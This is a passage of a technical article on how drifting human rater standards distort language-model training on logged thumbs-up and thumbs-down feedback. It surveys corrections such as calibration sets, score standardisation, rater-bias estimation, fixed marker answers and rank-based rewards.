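The standard doesn't affect the average update when the model trains on its own answers, but it can reverse the update when the model trains on the older log. With a standard of 4, both answers get positive scores, so training promotes both. But A is much more common in the log than in the model's own answers, so it gains at the expense of B, and the model gets worse even though every rater preferred B.

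Cao and colleagues prove more generally that lowering the baseline by a constant has the same effect as adding some plain imitation of the logged answers. Raters who are lenient by a constant amount would have the same effect, unless the method subtracts that amount. A little imitation can be useful because it keeps the new model close to answers for which the log has evidence, and Cao and colleagues show that a small, deliberate shift in the baseline relaxes the requirements on the data. But when the shift comes from raters changing their standard, the developer doesn't know its size.

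A baseline that is too high can also harm training. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied training on data from another model. In their theoretical analysis, a baseline below the average reward of the logged answers guarantees some improvement. Once the baseline reaches that average, the range of answers the trained model gives shrinks abruptly, usually to a single answer. Their experiments on a simple simulated task and with two language models trained on reasoning problems supported this analysis. Le Roux et al. (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, also found the baseline critical to off-policy performance when the data include bad examples.

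Users of the first version in the three-version log gave more thumbs-down than thumbs-up. If a developer counts these as −1 and 1, the average reward is below zero, so training without a further baseline would be on the dangerous side. For the other two versions, it would be on the safe side. A single baseline for the whole log would mean something different for each version, as a single pair of class weights does in KTO.

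People make a similar mistake when they learn values in one setting and use them in another. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people choose repeatedly between paired symbols. The prize was €1 in one pair and 10 cents in another, and in each pair one symbol paid out 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. Participants later chose between symbols from different pairs. They picked the better 10-cent symbol in 71 percent of the choices that included it, and the worse €1 symbol in only 41 percent, although the 10-cent symbol was worth 7.5 cents a turn on average and the €1 symbol 25 cents. They also tended to prefer the 10-cent symbol when choosing directly between the two.

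A mixture of absolute value and value relative to the pair best explained their choices, much as a rater's standard may adjust only partly. Relative values help people choose within a pair, particularly when the amounts are small, but mislead them when carried into a new comparison. A developer carries relative values over in this way when pooling thumbs ratings from different model versions. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* reports a related effect, in which people preferred one of two options with identical reward histories if it had previously appeared beside a poor alternative.

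### Humanline

Humanline, a modification of KTO, DPO and other methods, is the best-known attempt to bring human perception into training on old data. Studies commonly find that models do better when they train on their own fresh answers than on a fixed set of older ones. In *HUMANLINE*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) suggest that this is because fresh answers better match people's impression of what the model can produce.

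The argument uses a part of prospect theory that KTO left out, which is that people tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of ordinary ones. Someone offered a 20 percent chance of $100 and a 60 percent chance of $50 might act as if the chances were 30 and 50 percent. Liu and colleagues assume that people distort a chatbot's probabilities in the same way, so that a remarkably good or bad answer seems more likely than it is. They prove that the closer the training data's distribution is to the one a person perceives, the more accurately the data can represent that person's overall satisfaction with the model. The perceived distribution is a distorted version of the model's real one, so the model's own answers should be fairly close to it, and closer than answers from a much better or worse model.

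Even fresh answers don't match perfectly, because they follow the real probabilities rather than the perceived ones. Liu and colleagues propose selecting from any available data in a way that imitates this distortion. They prove that clipping, a step in two popular reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, is a special case of this selection. Developers introduced clipping to keep training stable by limiting how much a change in a token's probability can affect it.

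Humanline adds two steps to an existing method:

- **Syncing.** Every k steps, the reference model takes on the weights that the model in training had just before its latest update. In ordinary KTO and DPO, the reference model never changes.
- **Clipping.** Before calculating the loss, the software limits the ratio of each token's probability under the two models to a fixed range. A range of about 0.22 to 4.48 worked best.

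In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to follow instructions, using either older answers, older answers with Humanline, or fresh answers that the model wrote during training. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to a stronger model's, adjusted for length.

| Method | Older answers (%) | Older answers with Humanline (%) | Fresh answers (%) |
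|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |

Training on fresh answers gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on older ones, and Humanline closed almost all of that gap. With GRPO, Humanline also took less than a sixth as long as training on fresh answers. Syncing accounted for most of the improvement, but the models also needed clipping to catch up.

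The result for KTO depends on whether win rates are adjusted for answer length. Without the adjustment, Humanline raised KTO's win rate only from 14.1 to 14.7 percent, compared with 19.5 percent when KTO was trained on fresh answers. The Humanline model wrote shorter answers, and AI judges tend to favour long ones, so the adjusted figures may be fairer. When the older answers came from a Gemma model instead, Humanline raised the unadjusted rate from 15.3 to 20.3 percent.

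Humanline does not make all old data equally good. With DPO and Humanline, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 67.5 percent when trained on answers from a smaller Gemma model, slightly above the 66.5 percent with fresh answers. It reached only 56.3 percent when trained on answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Liu and colleagues found that old answers worked poorly if the starting model assigned them very low probability.

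These experiments did not measure how people's standards change. A reward model scored the answers, and the researchers split pairs into single labels for KTO, so any standard common to both answers in a pair had already cancelled out. The curve describing how people distort probabilities came from experiments with money. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not apply to text and that measuring it over all the answers a chatbot could give would be intractable.

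Humanline also worked on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers. Performance normally fell when the model trained on answers refreshed only every 64 steps, but with Humanline the model solved 59.3 percent of test problems, the same as with continually fresh answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the model reasons in language. A simpler explanation is that syncing and clipping make training on old data more stable, whether the feedback comes from people or a program.

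Liu and colleagues justify syncing partly by saying that the standard for judging a model changes as the model changes, so the reference model should change too. But someone who rated the first version of a chatbot had expectations based on that version. Syncing moves the reference model away from the first version and towards the model now in training, and it leaves the ratings unchanged. In KTO, the reference model affects how strongly a rating changes the probability of an answer, but not whether that probability rises or falls. Humanline would therefore still make an answer of quality 6 from the first version more likely and one of the same quality from the third version less likely.

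### Fresh answers against old ones

Recent results mostly favour training a model on fresh answers of its own. In one test, *CroCo* (2026) used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on answers from a smaller model, aya-3B. EuroLLM's scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. When trained on its own answers, it had improved in 10 of 14 settings. The paper concludes that the source of the answers matters more than their quality. This fits with another of its results, in which aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers, so those answers could be useful for training.

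Researchers disagree about why fresh answers work better. Humanline's explanation is about perception, but Liu and colleagues list three others from earlier work. Fresh answers may cover more of what the model is likely to write, give it practice in writing good answers and not just recognizing them, or leave it with a simpler set of possible solutions to search. Arnal and colleagues suggest that a model has less to learn from another model's failures because it might never have made those mistakes. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* instead attributes the difference to weak control over the model once it has moved far from the answers in its training data.

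Comparisons of fresh and older answers often change more than the answers' age. In the Humanline experiments, the runs with fresh answers also updated the reference model after each round, while the ordinary runs with older answers kept it fixed. Updating the reference model was the more important of Humanline's two parts, so it may explain some of the advantage of fresh answers. In the main experiment, the older answers came from a separate copy of the same Llama model, so they weren't very different from what the model in training would write.

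*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) questions whether fresh answers are always better for DPO. For 2,000 prompts, it also compares the probability a model assigned to its own answers with the probability it assigned to answers from other sources. Depending on the model, its own answer was more probable in 84.3 to 96.5 percent of comparisons. In the rest, the answer from elsewhere was at least as probable, so "off-policy" answers differ greatly in how unfamiliar they are to the model.

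None of these explanations involves a change in raters' standards. Such a change could not have caused the gap in the Humanline experiments, because the same reward model scored the older and the fresh answers and had no memory of earlier ones. Old answers can therefore be worse training data even when the standard is stable. Thumbs from an earlier chatbot may reflect old standards as well as old answers, and a method that corrects for the old answers may not correct for the old standards. If last year's log trained a worse model than this year's, a developer could not tell from that result alone whether the old answers or the old standards were the cause.

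## Ways to correct for shifting standards

A developer who can measure how much raters' standards have shifted can subtract that shift from the ratings. Most methods come from tests of translation and speech, where the organizers decide who rates what. Thumbs-up ratings from a live chatbot are harder to correct because users choose what to ask and what to rate.

### Calibration sets

One method is to have every rater score the same fixed items, called a calibration set, alongside their ordinary work. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, give the example of a rater who averages 3.2 on the set when the consensus score is 3.0. Because this rater is too lenient, the organizers subtract 0.2 from all of the rater's other scores.

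The researchers tested the method on translations between English and 14 other languages. Different people had to score different languages, so a strict group of evaluators could make a good system look bad. Professional translators rated from 1 to 5 how well each machine translation kept the meaning. They also rated 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each with one machine translation and one human translation, that several earlier evaluators had agreed on how to rate. The researchers then calculated one shift for each language pair.

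Some of the shifts were large. Among translations into English, Bulgarian gained 0.49 points, while Slovenian lost 0.41 and fell from second place to fifth. Portuguese rose from fifth to second. The researchers found this ranking more plausible because Portuguese is close to English and their system had a lot of Portuguese training data. Across all languages and both directions, the scores' correlation with an automatic measure of translation quality rose from 0.80 to 0.85.

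This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true scores and Licht and colleagues themselves have little faith in the automatic measure. Evaluators also compared a translation with a foreign original in their ordinary work, but compared two English sentences in the calibration set. The method works only if they were equally strict on both tasks.

Subtracting a constant also assumes that a rater's scores have all shifted by the same amount. The researchers tried to allow for uneven shifts by using scores for human translations as a second fixed point. The correlation then rose only to 0.84, and the adjusted score for Georgian into English was 0.90, below the scale's minimum of 1.

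Knowles and Lo found differences between annotators' scores that neither shifting nor stretching can remove. They examined calibration sets of up to 100 sentences, which 8 to 17 annotators per language pair had scored on a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator never gave a score below 52, and another scored every sentence between 83 and 87. Some gave mostly scores near the two ends of the scale, while others stayed mostly in the middle. Matching the averages and spreads of two such annotators' scores doesn't give the distributions the same shape or make the annotators agree about which translations are better. For English–Japanese, the median rank correlation between pairs of annotators was only 0.25.

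Annotators mostly kept the same habits in their later work, so a small calibration set can reveal how someone uses the scale. The set adds proportionally less work for people who go on to score more sentences. A set of 100 sentences added about 3 percent to the work of the median English–Chinese annotator, who scored 3,600 more, and about 12.5 percent to that of the median English–Japanese annotator, who scored only 800 more.

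A single round of calibration corrects for differences between raters. Correcting for changes over time would require the same raters to score the calibration set again at intervals, and they might remember their earlier scores. Organizers could reduce this problem by drawing different items each time from a large pool of items whose quality is known.

### Standardising scores

Without a calibration set, researchers often standardise each rater's scores. They subtract the rater's average and divide by the standard deviation:

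z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

This puts lenient and strict raters on the same scale, but it can erase real differences. Suppose two equally strict people each rate three answers, and the strong model is one point better than the weak one.

| Model rated | Scores | Average | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Strong model | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | −1, 0, 1 |

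If two people each rate a different model, subtracting each person's average rating makes the models look identical. Less of the difference between the models is lost if both people rate both models. If they rate the same number of answers, but one gets nine tenths of them from the weak model and the other gets nine tenths from the strong one, subtracting their averages preserves 36 percent of the difference. It preserves the whole difference only if both people see the two models in the same proportions. An analysis that estimates the raters' strictness and the models' quality together can recover the whole difference from the uneven mixture, because each person has rated both models.

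Standardising within batches can distort even one person's scores, because the same raw score becomes a higher z-score in a batch of poor translations than in a batch of good ones. In the 2022 translation data, Knowles and Lo found that the rank correlation between an annotator's raw and batch-standardised scores was usually above 0.9 but fell as low as 0.76. They recommend calculating each annotator's average and standard deviation from the calibration set, where everyone has seen translations of the same quality.

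Standardising each chatbot user's ratings within each month would remove the effect of any rise in standards. It would also hide any improvement in the answers, because every month would look equally good.

### Estimating each rater's bias

If several people rate the same item, their ratings can serve as the common standard. In *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction*, Akrami and Gamper (2022) compared each listener's scores with the average of other listeners' scores for the same clips. They treated the average gap as the listener's bias and subtracted it from that listener's scores. They also tried a linear correction that could shrink or stretch a listener's scores.

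On 29,294 clips with at least ten ratings each, both corrections brought most listeners' ratings closer to those of a separate group who had rated the same clips. The corrections helped training much less. When Akrami and Gamper corrected the scores used to train a program that predicts speech quality, its typical error fell from 0.611 to 0.608 points. But they could identify the raters for only 8,190 of the more than 140,000 training clips, so a much larger improvement was unlikely.

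Correcting the scores used to test a program had a larger effect. The program's error fell from 0.586 to 0.535 with the simple correction and to 0.392 with the linear one. But its predictions correlated almost equally with both sets of corrected scores. The linear correction may have reduced the error mainly by pulling the scores closer together, which makes them easier to predict but not more accurate. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

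Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied a related correction to ratings of language models. The method starts with a reward model trained on comparisons pooled from many people. For each rater, it estimates an offset and a slope that convert the reward model's score into that person's score from 0 to 100. Estimates based on a few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls them toward the average for all raters, using the weight

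ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the true variance between raters and V is the uncertainty in the estimate of one rater's offset. Suppose raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one person appears to be 20 points more generous than average. If the standard error of that estimate is also 10 points, ω is one half, so the method treats the person as 10 points more generous. If the standard error is 5 points, the method treats them as 16 points more generous.

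In a test with 1,394 people, the correction reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or by 8.6 percent. Much of the gain came from learning how generous each person was, since some of it remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. With reward models trained to score coherence, the correction increased the error for two of three models from the Llama family. It cannot improve the choice between two answers for the same person, because adding an offset and multiplying by a positive slope leave the order unchanged.

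These methods give each rater one permanent bias. If all raters become stricter together, comparing each person with the others won't reveal it.

### Removing the influence of the previous item

A rating also depends on the item before it, and a developer can try to subtract that influence. Rearranging the equation that Schifferstein and Frijters fitted to ratings of sugar solutions gives

corrected rating = (rating − 0.36 × previous rating + 0.43 × usual rating of the previous item) / 1.06

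Suppose a rater marks a solution at 80 millimetres on the line, just after giving 90 to one that people usually rate 70. The corrected rating is about 73, because part of the 80 comes from the rater being lenient at the time. If the rater had given the previous solution its usual 70, the corrected rating would be 80.

The correction requires knowing how the previous item is usually rated. This was known for five sugar solutions that 30 people tasted repeatedly, but most chatbot answers have only one reader and so have no usual rating. A reward model's score could be used instead, but it would add the reward model's errors.

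The correction can also remove real differences in quality. The sugar solutions came in random order, so a high rating for one was no evidence about the next. But consecutive answers in a conversation come from the same chatbot and often concern the same question, so they may be similar in quality. If both are good, subtracting part of the first rating makes the second answer look worse than it is. Earlier answers may also help the user judge the current one, as earlier clips helped listeners judge a speaker's feelings.

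A correction formula could improve the ratings only slightly, since the previous solution and its rating explained less than one percentage point of the variation in the sugar ratings. For paid annotators, shuffling unrelated answers achieves much of the same result without a formula. Neither method corrects for a standard that rises over months.

### Saved answers as fixed markers

Users of a deployed chatbot write their own prompts, so they seldom rate the same answer. A developer can collect repeated ratings of the same answers by saving some prompts and answers and showing them to a few users in every period. Because the saved answers never change, a fall in their approval rate suggests that users have become harder to please.

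In the three-version log from the previous section, approval of an answer of quality 6 fell from 77 to 60 and then to 40 percent. If the developer had shown one such answer throughout as a marker, these rates would place it 0.75 standard deviations of noise above the standard for the first version, 0.25 above for the second and 0.25 below for the third. The developer could then infer that the standard rose by half a standard deviation with each new version.

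The developer could use this result in KTO by choosing class weights for each version that balance the thumbs-up and thumbs-down on the marker. This puts the line between promoted and demoted answers at the marker's quality in all three versions. Measuring the standard with a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 160 ratings of the marker. If users rate 2 percent of what they see, the developer would have to show the marker 8,000 times per period.

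Nobody appears to have trained a chatbot on thumbs corrected in this way, but researchers have used markers to correct evaluations. In the 2025 study *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, people rated research ideas in two waves. AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave, but an unchanged human-written idea, included as a control, rose by 0.44 points. Subtracting that rise eliminated the apparent improvement. The raters had become more generous, the opposite of what happened on Chatbot Arena. One repeated idea is a weak marker, though, because its score might have changed for reasons specific to that idea.

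Chen and colleagues tested a looser version on Arena, using unchanged models as markers. For each of 18 models, they estimated monthly changes in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include it, and subtracted these changes from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points, although three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Because the correction came from other models, the reduction is good evidence that most of the change was common to all of them. But the correction would also remove the effect of harder prompts, because the old models had to answer new questions. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend saved prompts and answers as a stricter marker.

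A saved answer about prices or current events becomes wrong with time, and users would then be right to reject it. A developer who mistook this for a rise in standards would adjust the ratings of all new answers too far upward. Users may also have separate standards for poems and tax advice, so each kind of prompt needs its own saved answers.

Even an accurate correction may remove something the developer wants to keep. If people now need better answers than they did two years ago, a rise in their standards is useful information. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting both the raw and corrected measures.

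### A standard for each user and period

A developer could also use ratings from people who rated in more than one period. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, did this with paid reviewers of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. One reviewer scored recordings in every batch, and in late May a second, stricter reviewer began scoring about half of each batch. A third scored part of one batch.

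The change in the average score from one batch to the next is then

change in the agent + Σ (change in reviewer's share × reviewer's bias) + noise

The second reviewer scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower, so giving this person half the work lowered the average by about 0.4. This offset most of the agent's improvement, so the raw scores flattened. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito estimated that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

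The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's strictness stayed constant and that the two reviewers' recordings were equally hard. If both reviewers had become stricter at the same rate, the agent would seem to have improved less than it did.

A developer could allow for changing standards by estimating a separate standard for every user in every month. Most users give too few ratings for this, so the estimates would have to rely heavily on other users' ratings, as in Raj's method. A harder problem arises if everyone moves to a new version on the same day, because the developer could then mistake the whole change in quality for a change in standards.

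A gradual release avoids this because two versions are live at once. If the company assigns users to them at random, both groups start with the same standard on average, and early differences in approval reflect differences between the versions. Overlaps between the first and second versions, and later between the second and third, would allow all three to be compared. But the errors add up with each added comparison, and the groups' standards may diverge if an overlap lasts long enough for users to get used to their version.

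Zhang and Esposito also calculated how often to repeat an evaluation. When evaluations are precise, the best interval between them is proportional to the square root of the ratio of an evaluation's cost to the rate of drift. Their formula concerns drift in the agent, but the same reasoning applies to raters' standards. If the variance a standard gains each week quadruples, the developer should measure the standard twice as often.

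### Balancing thumbs within each version

The developer can balance classes within each version by giving thumbs-up and thumbs-down equal total weight, so that a version with strict users no longer supplies more negative than positive training. This method needs no markers or repeat users. It is the equivalent, for thumbs ratings, of standardising within a batch, and it also treats every version's average answer as equally good.

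The table compares this method with balancing on a marker of quality 6 in the three-version log. In each case, a thumbs-up has a weight of 1.

| Version | Approval of marker | Thumbs-down weight from marker | Approval of version | Thumbs-down weight from version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 77% | 3.4 | 42% | 0.73 |
| Second | 60% | 1.5 | 58% | 1.4 |
| Third | 40% | 0.67 | 73% | 2.6 |

Users of the first version were lenient, so their thumbs-down should count for more, but balancing by version makes them count for less because that version's weak answers got so many. Balancing by version would be right if the answers had stayed equally good and only the standard had changed, for example after a redesign of the rating buttons. Nobody appears to have tested balancing by version on thumbs ratings collected under different standards.

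Ma and colleagues keep separate running averages for positive and negative examples. This doesn't correct for shifting standards, because it steadies the loss baseline but doesn't change the labels raters gave when they were lenient.

### Paired comparisons and ranks

Occasional paired comparisons can measure the improvement that thumbs-up ratings understate. In the three-version log, approval rises from 42 percent for the first version to 73 percent for the third, which would correspond to a 2-point improvement in average quality if the standard were fixed. If people compared randomly chosen answers to the same prompts from these two versions, they would choose the third version's answer 87 percent of the time, which corresponds to a 4-point improvement. The 2-point difference is the rise in the standard. About 400 comparisons would measure the improvement to within roughly 0.6 points.

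Chen and colleagues propose asking for both a choice between two answers and a judgment of whether each is acceptable. On Arena, someone who votes "both are bad" doesn't choose between the answers. As standards rise, more pairs drop out of the count of wins and losses this way, and the remaining pairs may not be typical. Requiring a choice every time would prevent this. However, people may notice different qualities when they see two answers together, so the comparison may not measure quite the same thing as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.

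Using ranks instead of scores is another way to correct for a scorer's standard. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, an answer's reward is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If those answers score 3, 5, 6 and 8, an answer that scores 7 has a reward of 0.75. A scorer who is one point stricter gives the reference answers 2, 4, 5 and 7 and the new answer 6, so the reward is still 0.75. But if the stricter scorer rates only the reference answers and the new answer keeps its score of 7, the reward rises to 1.

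The method works with older data and has done well in training language models. On a set of programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an average pass rate of 20.9 percent before training, 30.2 percent after training with DPO, and 32.7 percent after training with this method. The scores came from reward models and automatic code tests, so this did not test whether ranks correct for changes in people's standards.

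Ranking answers against reference answers works poorly with thumbs ratings. A thumbs-up always gets the top reward of 1, and a thumbs-down gets the share of reference answers that also received a thumbs-down. A stricter rater can still lower an answer's reward from 1 to that share by giving it a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up. Ranks also discard the general level of quality, so the best of several bad answers gets the same reward as the best of several good ones.

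### When quality and standards can't be separated

Suppose one version of a chatbot was live only last year and another only this year, with no saved answers or comparisons to connect them. Thumbs depend only on the difference between an answer's quality and the rater's standard (u − c), so the developer can't tell whether both rose by the same amount or neither changed. Recording who gave each thumb doesn't help, because the same users may all have become stricter.

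A developer who assumes that standards are fixed may get a badly wrong answer. On Arena, 17 of the 18 unchanged models received significantly more "both are bad" votes over time. Anyone who assumed a fixed standard would have concluded that all 17 had got worse.

Other signs of satisfaction may also depend on users' standards. Zhang and Esposito found that support tickets about the interviewing agent fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which supports their finding that the agent improved. But they point out that the number of complaints also depends on how readily people complain. Users with higher standards may complain more about the same fault.

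Markers and comparisons link older ratings to newer ones, but a marker can lose approval either because users' standards have risen or because they are reading more closely. If users have started to notice invented references, correcting for the drop as if standards had risen would restore the approval that invented references used to get. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to distinguish the two causes. If approval falls only for the flawed answers, closer reading is the likelier cause, and the developer should trust the newer ratings on those flaws.
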